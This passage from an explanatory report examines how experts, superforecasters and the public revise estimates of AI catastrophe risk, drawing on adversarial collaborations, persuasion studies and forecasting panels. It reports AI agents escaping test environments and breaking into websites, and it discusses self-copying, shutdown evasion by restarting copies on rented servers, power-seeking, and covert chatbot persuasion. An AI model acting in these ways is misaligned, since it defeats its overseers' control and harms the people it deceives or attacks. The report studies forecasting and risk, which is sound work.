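Even this small reduction depends on whose forecast one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because Yael expects no change on average and Blake barely moves. With Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9 points. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks reassuring news is more likely than Yael does.

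Rosenberg and colleagues suggest other reasons why the cruxes were weak. The years to 2030 may reveal little about the rest of the century, and better questions may exist. The researchers also didn't ask how people would react to several events together. A model that copied itself, evaded shutdown and influenced an election might change a sceptic's mind far more than any one of these events would.

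### What has happened since 2023

Recent events are relevant to the METR question but don't clearly answer it. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, Moody (2026) counts three major incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and took unauthorised actions, including breaking into websites. METR's president, Chris Painter, discussed such incidents before a US Senate subcommittee at the end of September (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

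The sceptics had asked for real demonstrations of danger, and these incidents are closer to that than anything available in 2023. But an agent can leave a test environment without being able to copy itself or resist deactivation, and the question requires an evaluator to find all three abilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is about a different danger, that AI will speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

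The wording is also ambiguous. To "avoid deactivation", a system could need only to rent servers from several companies and restart a copy whenever someone shuts one down, or it could need to break into secure computing centres and hide there, which is much harder. One sceptic said they could imagine models meeting the conditions in an "underwhelming" way, so a positive finding might change their mind less than the forecasts imply.

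Another crux was whether developers would try to disable an AI system that had cost at least $10 million to build after it sought power, for example by hacking or manipulating people. The sceptics gave this a 5% chance and the concerned group 30%. The incidents include behaviour of this kind, but the answer depends on how the developers responded. Even a clear yes would settle little, because the median sceptic would still put the risk at only 0.2%.

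Progress in mathematics would matter even less. One crux was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving at least one of several famous mathematical problems. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. Neither group expected it to change their p(doom) much. The sceptics' median was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group's was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't. Even very impressive progress can leave this dispute almost unchanged if people don't see that kind of progress as dangerous.

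### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups disagreed less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

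In follow-up calls and written comments, sceptics explained why so much time might pass. AI might still need people for a few important tasks, much as self-driving cars have struggled with the last difficult situations. Robots may lag behind software, and an AI needs physical abilities to control physical resources. Societies might also decide not to use powerful systems widely. The median sceptic gave this about a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

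One participant suggested a survey about a wider range of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, a halving of the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10.

| When one of these first happens | Concerned median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

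The last row implies a 40% chance of a bad outcome for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to nearly 40% rather than 30% because medians of separate questions can be inconsistent. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement is about timing.

That is probably true, but the question also combines very different outcomes, which makes the groups look more alike. For outcomes before 2100, the sceptics put most of their probability on misery and hardly any on extinction. The median sceptic gave AI a 0.02% chance of deliberately wiping out humanity by then, compared with 12% in the concerned group. The survey doesn't show whether the two groups would agree about extinction alone over a thousand years. Nobody has a track record of forecasting as far ahead as the year 3000, and some of the agreement may reflect people's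 reluctance to give extreme answers.

Some sceptics considered the danger important despite their low estimates. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies. The sceptics' median estimate for that outcome was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%, so the two groups disagreed about more than whether a few people in remote places would survive.

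### Trust in theoretical arguments

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they found it extraordinary to claim that a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out within decades. The concerned group found it extraordinary to claim that humans would keep their place alongside something more intelligent, and pointed to the many large mammals that disappeared after humans arrived.

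A concerned participant called Teshi observed that sceptics tend to list what must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while concerned people list what must go right for it to survive. If catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, each with a 30% chance, the risk is 0.8% (0.3⁴). If survival requires four things to go right, each with a 90% chance, humanity has a 66% chance of surviving (0.9⁴), so the risk is 34%. None of the probabilities for individual steps is extreme, yet the two estimates differ about as much as those of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Both calculations assume that the steps are independent. The first understates the risk if one failure makes the next more likely, and the second overstates it if one success makes the next more likely.

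The concerned group was more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. The sceptics thought such arguments could show that a danger was possible, but not that it was likely. Both groups gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, there would be a solution in principle to the problem of making AI pursue human values, and that most people who had thought carefully about it would agree it should work. If this happened, the concerned group's median p(doom) would fall to 2%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a panel chosen by the concerned side would decide whether it had happened, so the difference may also reflect how much each group trusts those experts.

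80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that the two sides also disagreed about humanity's ability to coordinate and regulate AI, and that sceptics generally saw the world as more resilient to catastrophes. These beliefs come from a lifetime of reading and experience, and an eight-week debate about AI could not cover everything that supports them.

### Whose change of mind would count

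Among the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance it happens | p(doom) if it does | p(doom) if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's estimate reaches 5% | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 17% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | Sceptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
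| | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so a row need not describe any single person.)

The question about safety researchers would also widen the gap between the two groups' estimates more than any other question. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered it would not change their estimate at all. One explained that these researchers think very differently and hadn't been convincing so far, so any change would depend on why the researchers had changed their minds. If the researchers stay worried, as both groups expect, concerned participants will become slightly more worried and the sceptics' estimates will stay the same.

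Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to come from trust in other people's judgement than from loyalty to a group. If people whose judgement you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something surprising that would probably convince you too. This reasoning is reasonable, but it also helps the disagreement persist, because each side will discount a change of mind among people whose judgement it already considers poor.

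The organisers could have separated the two explanations by also asking participants what their estimates would be if their peers changed their minds and the participants had already examined everything that persuaded those peers. If peers' views matter to participants only as a sign of evidence they haven't seen, the change of mind should add little. If participants still wanted to change their estimates to match their group's, loyalty would be a better explanation.

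### What 22 people can show

Rosenberg and colleagues resampled their data to see which results might be due to chance. The question of whether superforecasters would change their minds was more informative to sceptics than each of the other questions in about 75% of the resamples. The order of most of the sceptics' lower-ranked questions was largely due to chance.

The organisers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so the results don't show how people with moderate views would respond. They also chose people who were good at explaining themselves and working with others, which should have made progress easier and makes the lack of it more striking. But the concerned specialists came largely through the project's funder, which supports work on AI risk, and a broader group might have been less worried or easier to persuade.

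There was also no control group. If the institute had asked 22 similar people for their estimates in April and June, without any discussion, it could have measured how much of the change came from the news. The reasons participants gave are a useful substitute, but people are often poor judges of why they changed their minds.

People's forecasts of their own future reactions are even weaker evidence. Concerned participants had generally expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but policy developments became the most common reason for lowering them. Participants also answered the question about two escalating disasters twice. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant expected to have a p(doom) of 37% if the disasters happened. In the hour-long version, the median was 17%. The disasters had changed from a reason for more concern to a reason for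 slightly less, perhaps because early disasters could provoke a strong response.

### Starting assumptions, standards of evidence or loyalty

Different starting assumptions can explain much of the disagreement. As in the tournament, the participants didn't begin with the identical priors that Aumann's theorem requires. They also had little new evidence about AI to share, since they mostly exchanged comments about facts that everyone could look up.

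But the two sides disagreed about what the evidence meant, as well as about how likely a catastrophe was. If they had disagreed only about the likelihood, the same finding would multiply everyone's odds by the same factor. A positive finding on the METR question would multiply Yael's odds by about 1.5. It would take a sceptic called Gus from 0.5% to 5%, multiplying the odds by about 10, and another called Kim from 0.02% to 5%, multiplying them by over 250. A concerned participant called Ume would go from 60% to 3%, dividing the odds by almost 50. Ume reasoned that people would hardly dare to run such a test on a really dangerous system, and that a powerful model that openly displayed these abilities would probably be on our side.

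The participants had different ideas of how AI development would unfold, so they would draw different conclusions from the same event. When asked how they would react if the world economy grew by over 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 said they would be more worried, eight less worried and four no different. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, and others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was close. Both groups were divided on this question, so group loyalty alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

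Loyalty may still have played some part, since people had publicly joined a side and the organisers called them "skeptics" and "concerned" throughout. But the sceptic who doubled a forecast because most people's were higher was deferring to everyone, including the opposing group. Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that personality may have mattered, because the sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, but with 11 people in each group this is only a guess.

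Other adversarial collaborations suggest that a lack of decisive evidence limits belief change as much as the people involved do. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated, so small changes are common even when researchers can run experiments together. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate*, two camps disagreed about how people perceive the share of minorities in a group of faces. They designed two experiments together, and their confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the results. The participants in the AI project could agree on what to look for, but they had no comparable experiment to run, and most of their questions won't resolve until 2030.

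## How long changes last, and how beliefs move with events

Most experiments with arguments about AI risk measured people's beliefs within minutes or hours of exposure. AI Impacts and the Existential Risk Observatory asked for a new estimate right after the reading, and Kestin and Soares polled their Harvard audience the same evening. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments, but with different people each time, so they didn't track whether anyone's beliefs stayed changed. A shift that lasts a year matters much more than one that fades within days, but we can't tell from these studies which kind occurred.

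A few projects did question the same people again after weeks or months.

| Project | Time between first and last answers | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Gates's interviews with AI researchers | Five to six months | Gates asked whether the interview had a lasting effect on people's beliefs, not what those beliefs were |
| The 2022 forecasting tournament | About four months | The debate was still going on for most of that time |
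| The 2023 project with sceptics and concerned participants | About two months | The debate was still going on for most of that time |

Researchers did not question members of the public again after a delay in any of the best-known experiments on AI risk arguments, so there is almost no direct evidence on how long a change in p(doom) lasts.

### Follow-ups on other political subjects

Research on other subjects gives a rough idea of how long such changes last. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) gave people from an online job site either one of five newspaper columns to read or nothing. The columns made libertarian arguments about subjects such as railways, Wall Street and climate change, and one was Rand Paul's case for a flat tax. Participants answered the same policy questions straight away and again after 10 and 30 days,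 without seeing the column again. Of the 3,571 who started, 84% answered the second survey and 69% the third.

The columns initially moved readers toward the writer's view by an average of 0.52 standard deviations, according to the article's *Errata*. That is about five times the effect that Coppock considers typical of a persuasive message. About half of the initial effect remained after ten days. It was hardly any smaller after 30 days, although Coppock and colleagues had expected it to keep shrinking. If the effect had halved every ten days, only an eighth would have remained by then.

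One column, about health care for veterans, raised agreement with its authors by 28 percentage points at first, and agreement was still 14 points higher a month later. These figures come from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that paid the participants and employed two of the researchers.

Coppock and colleagues suggest that a column changes readers' views at first in two ways. It brings certain considerations to mind, an effect that soon wears off, and it gives readers new information, which stays with them. The woman with eight considerations showed a similar pattern when her estimate jumped after she read a new argument and later fell part of the way back. If this explanation is right, someone who learns something new should keep more of the change than someone who is only reminded of what she already knew. An essay on AI risk might therefore have had a more lasting effect in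 2022, when few people had heard the argument, than it would now.

Coppock and colleagues also take the lasting effect as evidence that people were not just trying to please the researchers, which is known as a demand effect. But people might remember their first answers and repeat them, so the researchers added a distraction to the second survey for half the participants. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), an experiment with chatbots, cites evidence that telling participants the purpose of a study hardly changes its effects. So demand effects may be less of a problem than the designs of the AI risk surveys suggest.

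The effects of political advertising fade faster than those of newspaper columns. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011, *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*) randomised when and how heavily about $2 million of television and radio advertising ran in each media market during a 2006 campaign for governor of Texas. They found no sign that the effect lasted into the following week. In the 2000 presidential campaign, most of the effect of advertising also faded quickly, but some lasted at least six weeks. A 30-second advert contains much less information than a column, which may be why less of its effect survives. Opposing campaigns can also reply to adverts, whereas participants in a survey experiment usually hear one side.

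### Conversations with chatbots

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest follow-up of a persuasive conversation, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had British adults discuss political issues with AI models that tried to persuade them. A month after the first of their three experiments, they again questioned people who had talked with GPT-4o. In one set of conversations, 36% of the immediate effect remained, and in another, 42%.

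The conversations were 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which implies an immediate effect of about 10 points for the conversations and 7 for the message. About 4 points would have remained after a month, nearly as much as the immediate effect Coppock expects from a typical message.

Lasting changes in belief are not necessarily improvements. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. For example, 62% of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when its instructions emphasised information, compared with 78% under other instructions.

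What people hear afterwards also affects how long a change in belief lasts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief, but a later correction reversed the rise. Similarly, someone who reads an alarming essay about AI may keep less of the change if they then read a good rebuttal.

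The table compares the share of the initial effect that remained in each case, including the figure from Coppock's later work on various survey messages.

| What people read or heard | Time since exposure | Share of the initial effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper columns | 10 days | About half |
| Newspaper columns | 30 days | About half |
| Various survey messages | 10 days | A third to a half |
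| Conversation with GPT-4o | One month | 36–42% |
| Campaign advertising in Texas | Up to one week | None detected |

*Challenging Partisan Expectations* also reports effects that lasted more than two weeks after people talked with a chatbot that spoke for their own party or the other one.

In all these studies, the researchers chose when people would receive the message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary life in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

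Eight weeks of subtle arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single conversation shifted them about ten times as much, by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The subtle arguments may have had little effect because the policy rarely came up, so the result doesn't show that repeated arguments have no cumulative effect. But Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, and that survey experiments therefore probably overstate its influence. Such experiments probably overstate the influence of essays on AI risk too, because participants have a reason to read to the end, while someone who finds the essay online can stop after the first paragraph.

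### What would remain of a small shift

The ten arguments in the AI Impacts polls raised the average p(doom) by about 1.3 points. If half of that increase lasted a month, 0.65 points would remain. For someone who started at the average of 24%, an increase of 0.65 points would multiply the odds by about 1.04.

Detecting so small a difference would take a very large experiment. Suppose researchers compare people who read an argument with people who read something unrelated, and want an 80% chance of finding the effect at the usual 5% threshold. The number of people they need depends on how widely estimates vary. If the standard deviation of p(doom) is 25 points, which is a guess, then:

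people per group ≈ 15.7 × (25 / 0.65)² ≈ 23,000

Researchers can reduce this number by also asking for p(doom) before the reading and adjusting for those answers. If the first and last answers have a correlation of 0.8, this removes 64% of the variation and lowers the requirement to about 8,400 per group. Researchers also need to allow for dropouts, so the last column below assumes that 69% of people return after a month, as in the study of newspaper columns.

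| Immediate shift in p(doom) | Shift left after a month | People needed at the follow-up | People needed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 points (AI Impacts) | 0.65 | 17,000 | 24,000 |
| 5 points (typical of persuasive messages) | 2.5 | 1,100 | 1,600 |
| 6.8 points (Existential Risk Observatory, first surveys) | 3.4 | 610 | 890 |

The main AI Impacts round had 500 participants. An experiment with 24,000 would be expensive but possible, since the first of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had 29,560. If only 36% of the shift lasted, as in one set of their conversations, the required number would nearly double. It would make more sense to start with the articles and videos that had larger effects, because they would need only a follow-up of ordinary size.

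A comparison group is even more important in a follow-up than in a ten-minute survey, because a month of news about AI could easily change the average p(doom) by more than 0.65 points. Researchers would need fewer people without one, but they couldn't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the news.

### How forecasts of AI's impact changed

People's beliefs also change over longer periods without anyone giving them a text to read. The best record of this is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public every month. The experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Most of the public group have taken part in earlier research and are unusually engaged, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population.

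In the summer of 2025, the panel forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Agriculture is at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. Participants gave a probability for each level, and the institute used these to calculate the average level they expected.

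The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the changes.

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
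| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels. Both groups moved further from the public, and the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64 levels.

The gap between specialists and superforecasters also narrowed in the 2022 tournament, but only because the specialists lowered their estimates. In LEAP, both groups raised their forecasts, and the superforecasters raised theirs more. Dropouts might explain the change in the tournament but not the one in LEAP, because there the institute compared the same people's answers over time. Superforecasters had more to correct because they had underestimated AI progress more than specialists had in the tournament.

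About 74% of participants, though, stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The AI Impacts polls showed a similar pattern. If these percentages describe the 264 experts and superforecasters, about 40 people rose that much and 29 fell that much, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Smaller changes must therefore have contributed to the rise in the averages.

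The changes were smaller than one might expect from people who are so unsure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. But a full level on Silver's scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so someone could learn a lot in nine months and still move by less than one level.

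A higher level also doesn't mean a higher p(doom), because AI could reach Level 9 by curing diseases. The superforecasters had raised their forecasts of AI's importance most, but in the same survey 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

LEAP has no comparable record for catastrophe. The panel made its forecasts between 19 May and 10 June 2026, but the institute published the results without figures from 2025, so they don't show whether people came to think a catastrophe more likely or whether the groups moved closer together. The next survey, which the institute describes in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered AI's benefits instead.

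The experts forecast the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

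| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 12% for almost the same outcome by 2100, higher than either figure in the last row. LEAP's experts come from a wider range of fields than those specialists, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

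The forecasts do suggest how much events could matter. Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance of rapid progress and an 80% chance of slow progress, ignores anything in between, and otherwise agrees with the medians. Her estimate of a catastrophe by 2100 is 3.6%:

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

If a year of impressive new models then doubles her chance of rapid progress to 40%, her estimate rises to 5.2%. This 1.6-point increase is close to the AI Impacts shift, but it multiplies her odds by about 1.5, compared with 1.07 in the AI Impacts case. If she became certain of rapid progress, her odds would be three times their starting value. Events can therefore change an estimate much more than a short argument does, even if they only change the person's view of how fast AI is improving. The example assumes that she would react as her forecasts imply, but the concerned participants in the 2023 project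 often predicted their own reactions badly.

The groups' order of concern is different for smaller disasters. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62% from experts and 35% from the public. Many people say in national polls that they fear AI could threaten human survival, yet LEAP's public group thought this far smaller disaster probably wouldn't happen. Much of this contrast is probably because the polls asked about worry, while LEAP asked about likelihood.

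### Public concern since 2023

YouGov found almost the same level of national concern that AI might end the human race in April 2026 as in 2023, although concern rose by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, their increase alone should have raised the national figure by almost five points. Much of the increase among liberals may have come after April, or other people, such as moderates, may have become less worried.

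The trend is much clearer in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, where the share of Americans who named AI, without prompting, as a possible cause of human extinction rose about fivefold between late 2022 and 2026. That share could have risen even if the level of concern stayed the same, because people who once said they were concerned only when a pollster raised the subject may now think of it themselves.

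YouGov's two national polls are three years apart, so concern could have fallen and recovered in between. None of these polls covers only the nine months between the two LEAP surveys. The closest evidence for that period comes from LEAP's public group, whose forecasts of AI's importance hardly changed. That group may have been unusual from the start, since people who repeatedly take surveys about the future probably follow the news more than most.

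### Why trends can't isolate the effect of events

Most people learn about an event from someone who is also explaining what it means. An article about an AI agent that escaped its test environment may quote one researcher who calls the escape a warning and another who calls it a software fault. If a reader becomes more worried, a later survey can't show whether the event or the argument persuaded her. So comparing the small effects of arguments with the longer trends above can't show that people respond more to events.

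Coverage can also change when events do not. If ten incidents happen each year, but newspapers reported two of them last year and all ten this year, the public will seem to be reacting to a more dangerous world. Events can also move beliefs in opposite directions. Faster progress worries many people, while new safety rules reassure some, including several participants in the 2023 project who credited policy for their lower estimates. A flat trend may therefore result from two large effects that cancel out.

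Experts and superforecasters both raised their forecasts of AI's impact. They may have been responding to the same events, or they may have read the same arguments, which would fit Coppock's account of parallel movement. The LEAP survey itself may also have changed its participants' beliefs, because someone who answers questions about AI every month and explains her reasoning has probably thought about it far more than she otherwise would have. National polls avoid this problem by drawing new samples, but the people who answer, or the groups they identify with, may change between polls.

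An unexpected event during a survey can help show how news changes beliefs, because some people answer before it and others after. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, experts predicted the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The institute that runs LEAP could compare people who answered just before the announcement with those who answered just after. People who answer at the last minute may differ from the rest, but the institute could adjust for this using their forecasts from earlier months.

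Such a comparison would still include the effect of any commentary that people read about the result. An experiment could separate the effect of an event from that of commentary by randomly assigning people to read a bare account of a recent incident, an argument that AI is dangerous, both, or neither. Researchers would ask everyone for their p(doom) before the reading, after it on the same day, and a month later. The experiment would work best with an incident that few participants had heard about, because a famous one may already have changed their answers.
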